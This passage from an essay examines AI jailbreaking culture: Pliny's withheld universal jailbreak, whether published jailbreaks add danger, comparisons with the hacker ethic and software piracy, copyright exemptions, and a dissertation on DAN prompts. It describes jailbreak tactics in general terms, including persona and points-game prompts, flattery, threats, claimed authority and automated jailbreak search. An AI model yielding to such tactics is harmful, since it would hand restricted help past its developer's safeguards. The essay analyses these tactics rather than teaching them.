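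Pliny's stated reason was about losing models, not about someone using the method to hurt people. These worries would lead to different decisions. A jailbreaker worried about bans might publish a dangerous method as soon as the political mood improved, while one worried about harm would keep it quiet even if the government had no interest in it.

Silence might not prevent a ban either. The Amazon researchers did not announce their findings on X, and the government acted anyway. A private report from Pliny to the developer could have reached officials just as theirs did. Staying silent removes one possible trigger for a ban, but professional testers are looking for the same weaknesses and will report what they find.

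Events that month also suggest that a universal jailbreak doesn't automatically lead to a ban. In the week of 11 July, the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after Washington lifted its limits on access, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. The newsletter compared this with the events that had forced Fable 5 offline. On Anthropic's scale, the institute's finding was much more serious than Amazon's, but there is no sign that it led to a similar order.

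Outsiders also cannot check a secret jailbreak. Claiming to have one took Pliny no effort, and Pliny had a respectable reason for not proving it. Pliny's record makes the claim believable, but a less scrupulous person could make the same claim and give the same reason without having found anything.

By early December there was no public sign that Pliny had released the method. Pliny was still active, though, and had leaked Claude Fable 5.2's system prompt in November. Pliny may now consider a leaked system prompt safe to publish and a universal jailbreak too risky, which would be a sensible distinction. The ban Pliny feared had not happened either, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models to the public that month.

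One decision by one person is weak evidence of a new norm. Pliny's example is unusually influential on a server with more than 50,000 members, but those members may have learned instead that a jailbreaker can win attention for a method without showing it to anyone.

### How much danger a public jailbreak adds

McCarthy says he has yet to see a prompt worth removing. His view rests on a common argument among jailbreakers that publishing a jailbreak adds little danger, because anyone determined to do harm can get the same help in other ways.

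Criminals don't need BASI or Pliny to get a model to comply. Trim's tutorial shows that they can teach each other to jailbreak. They can also use an open-weight model that somebody has retrained not to refuse, which needs no jailbreak. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whose makers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. People and programs had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE, though many of those downloads must have been for harmless purposes such as adult fiction, and the same person may account for dozens.

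The opposing argument is that each jailbreak matters more as models improve. A jailbreak that got ChatGPT to explain lock-picking in 2023 gave people information they could find in a library. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give a mediocre hacker abilities that very few people have.

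Both arguments, like Pliny's point about switching models, depend on how far the guarded models are ahead of the free ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability. This makes any particular jailbreak less important over time, but it isn't reassuring about cybercrime. The risk from jailbreaks is greatest in the months after a company releases a model that is well ahead of the rest, which is also when jailbreakers compete hardest to break it.

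Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, says that a skilled person may need only minutes to get a model to produce mild forbidden material, but that the most dangerous material can take days. Companies have evidently put most of their effort into protecting the subjects where a failure would be worst.

The difference in time also affects how much a published prompt helps the people who copy it. If 1,000 people copy a jailbreak that took five minutes to find and makes a chatbot swear, most of them could have found one themselves, so the post saves each of them a few minutes. If they copy one that took an expert three days to find and gets useful help with a weapon, very few of them have the expert's skill and fewer still would have kept trying for three days, so the expert has given them something they would probably never have had.

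The time it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore a rough guide to whether it is safe to publish. The British institute's testers, who were looking for help with cyberattacks, needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. They are specialists, and an amateur would probably have taken much longer. Pliny's teams of AI agents could shorten the work for everybody, because agents can keep going after a person would get bored. A limit based on hours of human effort would need revising whenever the tools improved.

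McCarthy's side has the stronger argument about most of what jailbreakers post. Swearing, gore and rude opinions are easy to get, and a public prompt for them makes almost no difference to anyone's safety. But even mild material can do harm when it involves a real person, as the bikini pictures did, and a prompt that takes minutes to write can still be cruel. The other side is right about a working universal jailbreak of the strongest model available. Pliny was right to keep the July method private, even though the reason had more to do with access than with harm.

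The weakest part of the jailbreakers' case is that nobody on a public server is well placed to judge how dangerous a prompt is. McCarthy would have to try it on the most dangerous subjects, know enough to tell whether the answers were correct, and compare them with those of weaker models. Anthropic, Amazon and the US government spent about two weeks on that question for a single report, while a volunteer moderator of a server with almost 9,000 members has a few minutes per post.

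## How jailbreaking compares with the older hacker ethic

Jailbreakers often defend sharing their prompts with arguments that programmers and phone enthusiasts worked out decades before ChatGPT. They have also inherited much of the older hackers' temperament. But most jailbreakers can't open up the systems that interest them the way early hackers usually could.

### The older ethic in its own words

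The journalist Steven Levy (1984) gave the hacker ethic its name in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*. The book describes a dozen or so programmers who gathered in the late 1950s around the TX-0, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They issued no manifesto, so Levy inferred six principles from their behavior. These were that access to computers should be total, information should be free, hackers should mistrust authority, hackers should judge one another by skill, computers can produce beauty, and computers can change people's lives for the better.

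The book led to a conference in November 1984, where about 125 hackers argued over whether the ethic had survived their becoming rich. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak complained about companies that decide not to sell a product and won't let its engineer have it either, which he called "a hiding of information". Stewart Brand, one of the organisers, replied with the remark that made the conference famous. According to the transcript in *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985), he began by saying that information wants to be expensive "because it's so valuable". He said it also wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out keeps falling, and that the two tendencies conflict.

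Most people quote only the second half of Brand's remark. Thirty years later, Levy (2014) reported in *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"* that Brand had been playing on the principle in Levy's book *Hackers* that information should be free.

Shortly after his arrest, Loyd Blankenship, a hacker known as The Mentor, wrote a much angrier text, *The Conscience of a Hacker*, which appeared in the underground magazine Phrack (The Mentor, 1986). It describes a clever, bored schoolboy who discovers computers and then, over the phone line, other people like himself. Blankenship said his crimes were curiosity, judging people by what they say and think, and "outsmarting you, something that you will never forgive me for". People still read the text, and the security expert Bruce Schneier marked its fortieth anniversary by posting an extract in *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (Schneier, 2026).

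The Mentor liked computers partly because they were unlike his teachers. If a computer made a mistake, it was because of something he had done, not because the machine disliked him or thought he was too clever. A chatbot that refuses a request is much more like those teachers. It politely turns down a harmless question because of what somebody else might do with the answer. This may be partly why refusals annoy some people so much.

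### More than one hacker ethic

Some of the hackers at the conference thought Levy had made them sound too much alike. Mark Miller, a programmer, had always believed in intellectual property and resented the suggestion that hackers were against it. Robert Woodhead, who co-wrote the game Wizardry, gave his programming tools to anyone who wanted them but would not let anyone alter the game, because "that's my soul in that product".

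*Hacker Practice*, by the anthropologists Coleman and Golub (2008), describes at least three hacker ethics. One is about privacy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, because he feared that the US Senate was about to ban such software. The FBI investigated him for years over its spread to foreigners, but the government never prosecuted him. Another is about sharing. Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer, wrote a licence that lets anyone copy and alter a program as long as they pass on the same freedom. The third belongs to the hacker underground, whose members enjoy getting past a barrier whether or not any good comes of it. The underground has had most of the press attention, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Hackers, Liberalism, and Pleasure*.

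Jailbreakers most resemble the underground, but Pliny's public repositories owe more to Stallman. This mix fits Coleman and Golub's view that hackers move between ethics the way multilingual people move between languages. Levy's list is therefore an ideal that many older hackers didn't live up to either, and jailbreakers shouldn't have to meet all of it to count as their heirs.

### Levy's six principles

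#### Access

Levy called one principle of the hacker ethic the "Hands-On Imperative". Hackers learn about a system by taking it apart, and they resent anybody who stops them. A hacker stuck at a badly timed traffic light wants to open the control box and fix it. The MIT group also went into storerooms after dark to take parts they needed, and didn't think of it as stealing, which Levy described as "a willful blindness".

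Jailbreakers feel the same resentment, and Grosse and Ebert's survey found that many are curious in the same way. But they can already use the chatbot, and lack only certain answers and a view of how the model produces them. A jailbreak can supply the answers but doesn't show how the model works, so jailbreakers follow this principle more in spirit than in practice.

#### Free information

Levy mostly used "information" to mean programs. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console. Anyone could use the best version and improve it. At the conference, Levy gave the example of Spacewar, an early computer game that got better because other people could read its code.

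Jailbreakers come closest to the older hacker ethic in sharing information freely. Jailbreak Chat and L1B3RT4S made prompts available to anyone, much as early hackers kept their programs in a drawer for others to use. Strangers repaired the DAN prompt for one another, and people who publish leaked system prompts apply the same principle to companies' own texts.

In July 2026, Pliny used the popular half of Brand's remark, "information wants to be free", in a post, and also claimed to have a universal jailbreak but kept it private. The other half of the remark, that information "wants to be expensive" because it is so valuable, helps explain why someone might do both. Copying a jailbreak costs nothing, but one that nobody else has is valuable because the company can't patch what it hasn't seen. Anthropic offered $20,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025, and the hacker Trim gave away a tutorial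 before trying to make money from a tool. Pliny's stated reason for keeping the jailbreak private was fear of bans, not money, but the information still seemed too important to give away.

#### Mistrust of authority

For the MIT hackers, authority meant IBM. Only its staff, whom the hackers called priests, could touch the machine, so customers handed them their punched cards. David McCarthy's complaints about Sam Altman are in the same tradition. Stallman told the conference that a hacker who sees no good reason for a rule will treat the bureaucracy behind it "as a challenge rather than as an authority that he must respect". Pliny describes being told no in almost the same way.

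Jailbreakers do much less to follow the second half of Levy's principle, "promote decentralization". They remain customers of a few large AI companies and mostly meet on platforms owned by a few other large companies. When Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, some members moved to decentralised sites, but many went to Discord.

#### Judgment by skill

The hackers around the TX-0 accepted Peter Deutsch, who was 12, although graduate students outside the group did not. Levy thought the hackers accepted him because they cared more about what he might add to hacking than about his age, not out of kindness. A pseudonymous jailbreaker with no known degree benefits from the same attitude.

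The older hacker culture could be harsh. Brian Harvey, who had been at MIT's AI Lab, recalled that anyone who wasn't a star got "dumped on a lot", which he hated. Another programmer, Bruce Baumgart, remembered nights at a lab when stronger hackers ruined weaker ones' work. The BASI server sounds friendlier, at least from the beginners who have thanked its members for teaching them. Judging people by skill also didn't bring in everybody. Only four of the hackers at the 1984 conference were women, and most jailbreakers are still men.

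Jailbreakers clearly believe in this principle but often lack the evidence to apply it. A programmer at MIT could run a program while others watched, but people who see a jailbreaker's screenshot have to trust that it is real. HackAPrompt, where a computer checked each entry, came much closer to the old standard than most posts on X do.

#### Beauty

Levy's best example is a routine for converting binary numbers to decimal. A clumsy programmer might need 100 instructions. The MIT hackers cut it to about 50 and then got stuck, because everyone assumed it needed a table of powers of ten. A quiet hacker called Jenson found a way to do without the table and got the routine down to 46 instructions. He posted it on a bulletin board, and his friends were unusually subdued for days.

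Jenson could remove instructions from his program because he knew what each one did. Few jailbreakers know which sentences of a prompt matter, which may be why their prompts have tended to grow. The HackAPrompt competition was unusual in rewarding short prompts.

The appeal of a good jailbreak is more literary, because people enjoy the character or the joke. The MIT hackers liked jokes too. Peter Samson wrote a program hundreds of lines long with a single comment, "RIPJSB", next to the number 1750. His readers eventually worked out that it meant "Rest In Peace Johann Sebastian Bach", who died in 1750. Pliny's decorative divider is a similar flourish. Jailbreakers share this sense of style, but their prompts seldom have the economy that Levy's hackers admired.

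#### A better life

Bob Wagner, another of the MIT group, spent two or three months writing 3,000 lines of code to make a very expensive computer imitate a desk calculator. He used the program for his homework, and his professor gave him a zero for using a computer. The person who got ChatGPT to rewrite "Baby Got Back" in the style of Chaucer was having the same kind of fun with an expensive computer that belonged to someone else.

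The early hackers were sure that computers had improved their lives and would improve everyone's. Jailbreakers are split about AI. Pliny hopes for a benevolent superintelligence, while one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed broke models to show that their makers couldn't control them.

Jailbreaking also offers a different satisfaction from programming. Samson loved that a bug, once fixed, stays fixed, and that the finished program is "exactly an image of what you meant". A jailbreak may stop working at any time, and its maker may never find out why it worked. Jailbreakers disagree about this principle more than any other, both with Levy's hackers and among themselves.

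### Handles, pranks and con artists

Jailbreakers' everyday habits most resemble those of underground hackers. Those hackers went by nicknames, called handles, and earned respect through feats that they then described at length online. According to a Phrack article that Coleman and Golub quote, a newcomer to one secretive group needed a member to vouch for them. BT6, Pliny's testing group, also vets people before admitting them.

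The love of pranks goes back further. Dennis Brothers, a programmer at the 1984 conference, said that "hack" meant a prank when he got to MIT in about 1964. Bruce Webster, who wrote games, recalled that a hacker was originally somebody without much skill who made up for it in volume, using "a shotgun rather than a high-powered rifle". That would also describe a jailbreaker who sends a chatbot the same prompt 100 times and posts the one success.

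Hackers also ran cons they called social engineering, in which they phoned an employee, pretended to be someone else and talked the employee into revealing a password. Coleman and Golub observe that a hacker who does this treats people as if they were computers, which release information when given the right input. Jailbreakers treat a computer as if it were a person. They flatter it, threaten it or claim to be its boss. Social engineering may be the older hacker skill that carries over best, because a model trained on human writing often responds to tricks that work on humans.

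Jailbreakers usually risk less than the older hackers did. Kevin Mitnick, the best-known social engineer, spent more than two years in custody before his sentencing and was held in solitary confinement for eight months. Hackers organised a "Free Kevin" campaign. A handle gave people like Mitnick some protection from prison, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write rude lyrics mainly risks losing an account. Even when the US government applied export rules in June 2026, as it had over Zimmermann's encryption program, it restricted Anthropic's models and did not target jailbreakers.

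### The pirates' race

The race to break a new model also has a precedent in the software piracy of the 1980s. Companies added copy protection to their disks, and pirates competed to release the first copy without it. They often put their group's name on the opening screen, much as the jailbreaker Pliny announces that a company has been "PWNED".

Andrew Fluegelman, who wrote a communications program called PC-TALK, told the 1984 conference that he had no hope of inventing copy protection "that some kid in San Diego wasn't gonna break the first night". He gave the program away instead and asked users for $35. He guessed that about a tenth of them paid, and joked that many commercial software companies couldn't claim even that. AI companies face the same kind of attacker, who may now have a team of AI agents. Fluegelman risked only lost sales by giving up on protection, but AI companies can't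 do the same because some of the answers they guard could help someone hurt people.

The pirates were as confident as Pliny is that no barrier would last. In an anonymous text that Coleman and Golub quote, a pirate reasons that "if one man can do it, another man can undo it".

Software pirates could prove their success more easily than jailbreakers can, and it lasted longer. Anyone with a disk could check whether a cracked program ran. Each program had to be cracked only once, because the company couldn't take back the copies people had at home or repair their protection. A chatbot stays on the company's computers, so the company can patch it overnight and every user loses the jailbreak at once. Jailbreakers then have to find a new one, which probably helps keep their forums busy.

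### Working on a machine they can't open

When a program crashed on the TX-0, its author could load a debugger, flip switches on the console and find the faulty instruction. Levy wrote that a hacker had to keep track of thousands of bits and predict where each would go next. A jailbreaker sends text to a model in a data centre and gets text back. By comparing responses, a patient jailbreaker can learn a lot about how the model behaves, but cannot see the steps that produce its answers.

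The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Doug Carlston, who ran a games company, told the conference that the hackers he knew at Harvard in the mid-1960s were liberal arts students. They gummed up the locks to sneak in at night, and learned by trial and error because they had manuals but no courses. Early phone hackers explored a remote network that belonged to somebody else. Wozniak, one of them, said he paid for the calls he would have made anyway and used his tricks only to explore.

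Phone hackers discovered that a tone of 2,600 hertz could control long-distance lines, and they built boxes that produced it. Jailbreakers, by contrast, usually discover that a certain wording tends to work without learning why, which is why some of them talk about alchemy and spells.

Jailbreakers also rebuild less than Levy's hackers, who took things apart in order to make better ones. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, and any repair is up to the company. Pliny's agents are a partial exception, since building a program that searches for jailbreaks is closer to what the MIT group did than typing another persona prompt is.

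#### Whether open-weight models change this

Open-weight models restore much of the access that jailbreakers lack, including a view of the model's internal activity. The researchers who strengthened or weakened refusal inside Falcon-Mamba-7B worked much as Levy's hackers did.

The older hackers would have wanted more than open weights. Stallman pointed out at the conference that owning a computer wasn't enough if its programs came without their source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, because then "you can't change the program around and learn something." People can change an open-weight model, but learning from it is harder because they get billions of numbers with no comments to explain them. Developers also often withhold the training data, so the download is closer to a finished program than to its source code.

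Someone who retrains an open-weight model and posts the result has a better claim to the MIT hacker tradition than someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT. The thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face suggest that many people have done this, though some will have followed someone else's instructions. Downloading one of these models takes no more understanding than pasting the DAN prompt into ChatGPT. With no opponent, it also lacks the contest that many hobbyists enjoy.

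### Whether a refused answer is withheld information

The slogan about free information assumes that somebody has the information and won't share it. This is true of a hidden system prompt, which the company has and could publish at any time. Wozniak's phrase about hiding information fits this case well.

The principle that information should be free applies less clearly to an answer that a model has not yet written. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock. Anyone can still find the facts in library books, but the company is declining to find them, sort them and explain them to a beginner. Wozniak said in his reply to Brand, "Information should be free but your time should not," and the company's refusal is closer to withholding a tutor's time than to withholding a document.

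The model's parameters may also contain the facts, but the company can't read the information about locks directly from them. It has to run the model, as the user would.

The slogan fits new work even less well. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it is producing text that did not exist before, so a company that refuses such a request is withholding a skill. There may be good arguments for giving more people access to that skill, particularly people who defend computers, but they concern who should have a powerful tool. They have little to do with the cost of copying, which was Brand's reason for saying that information wants to be free.

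And some of what a jailbreak produces, such as DAN's predictions, is invented, so there was never a secret to reveal.

### Owners and renters

AI jailbreakers took their name from iPhone owners, who had a much stronger legal case. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in their own phones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exceptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In 2010 phone owners won an exception that let them break the locks to run software they had obtained legally. Apple didn't have to help them, and could still try to fix the flaws they used.

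Phone jailbreakers had an appealing case because they owned their phones. Bill Burns, a hobbyist at the 1984 conference, had noticed that owning a computer ended the hacker's quarrel with authority. Somebody else decided what a hacker could do on a shared machine, but "if you own the micro there's no us and them". A chatbot subscriber owns a laptop but only rents access to the chatbot, which runs on the company's computers. Each jailbreak gets those computers to do work that the company has said it won't do, which makes it harder to describe as tinkering with one's own property. Subscribers can reasonably complain about an overcautious product, or want to know what its hidden instructions say, but this doesn't give them an owner's right to modify it.

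#### The 2024 decision on AI research

In the next decade, researchers asked for their own exemption so they could break digital locks for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as testing a model for bias. The U.S. Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The office still recommended more than two dozen exemptions that year in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), compared with two in the first round.

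The Office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Chatbot users, like renters, depend on the company for access, so they may have nothing left to test even if they win an exemption, whereas a phone owner would still have the phone.

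The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* partly welcomed the outcome because officials had confirmed that the law left a gap. Honest AI researchers still have no clear legal protection. The centre warned that breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security probably remains illegal, and that researchers could also break anti-hacking laws. Ordinary jailbreakers have less to fear from the copyright rule, since it is doubtful that typing an unusual request into a chatbot counts as breaking a digital lock.

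That round's exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024 and last three years (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The next round is under way, and *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) groups the new proposals into ten classes. It is unclear whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to send evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

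The U.S. Copyright Office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Its list of *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that protection looks likely to continue until October 2030. A red teamer looking for security holes would then have stronger legal protection than a researcher testing the same chatbot for political bias.

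### Jailbreaking as resistance

*Power at the Prompt*, the Warwick dissertation that interprets DAN as "counter-conduct", offers an alternative to the hacker comparison. It draws on Michel Foucault's account of how schools, barracks and prisons make people obedient by watching each person, correcting departures from the norm and keeping records. *Power at the Prompt* finds all three practices in chatbots. The company logs what users type, the model rewards clear, acceptable requests with good answers, and the logs become a kind of file on the user. Over time, users learn to phrase their requests in ways that get good answers.

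On this view, a jailbreaker resists from the inside by ordering an obedient chatbot to play a rebel, which the dissertation calls "ironic obedience". The dissertation also explains the points game in the later DAN prompts well. Safety training had rewarded the model for refusing, and now the user was taking points away when it refused.

The points game also shows the main difficulty with the interpretation. Foucault was writing about power over people. In the DAN prompt, the user acts as a harsh warden to a chatbot character, watching it, judging it and threatening to end its existence. If this is resistance to discipline, the user resists by taking over the discipline and applying it to the chatbot.

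The dissertation uses about 500 prompts and policy documents and no interviews, so it can't show what jailbreakers wanted. Those who wanted to be governed differently would presumably be content if the rules improved, but many hobbyists would be disappointed to lose their game.

The term "resistance" fits McCarthy, who objects to a company deciding what people may ask, and it fits Pliny at least some of the time. A defender of the theory could argue that an act can be resistance whatever the person's motive, but the term would then also cover Kriminal.ai, which jailbreaks Grok and sells the answers to cybercriminals, and readers would learn little about anyone from it.

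Part of the history in the dissertation is also doubtful. It describes a newer kind of jailbreak, "legalistic mimicry", in which users quote the European Union's AI Act to the chatbot. According to the dissertation, they began doing this after OpenAI cited the law in its safety documents in 2024. But the dissertation cites Shen and colleagues' public dataset for these prompts, and the copy it analysed dates from December 2023, so none of them could have been a response to those documents. Users may well have tried this since then, but the dataset doesn't show it.

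The dissertation is more convincing on how jailbreakers and AI companies learn from each other. Companies learn what to fix from successful jailbreaks, while jailbreakers get ideas from the companies' published safety documents. Anthropic's new filter after the Amazon report is a clear example of a jailbreak leading to a stronger defence. The dissertation concludes that nobody will ever build a jailbreak-proof system and that companies should give users a say in the rules.

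Jailbreaking has become much harder, even if the contest between jailbreakers and AI companies can go on indefinitely. Pasting in the DAN prompt was often enough in early 2023, but two years later only four entrants got through every level of Anthropic's challenge. Giving users a say in the rules might still be a good idea, especially for sex, politics and swearing, where the company's caution mostly protects its image. But it would do little to satisfy someone who jailbreaks for the reason The Mentor gave in 1986, the pleasure of outsmarting whoever made the rules.
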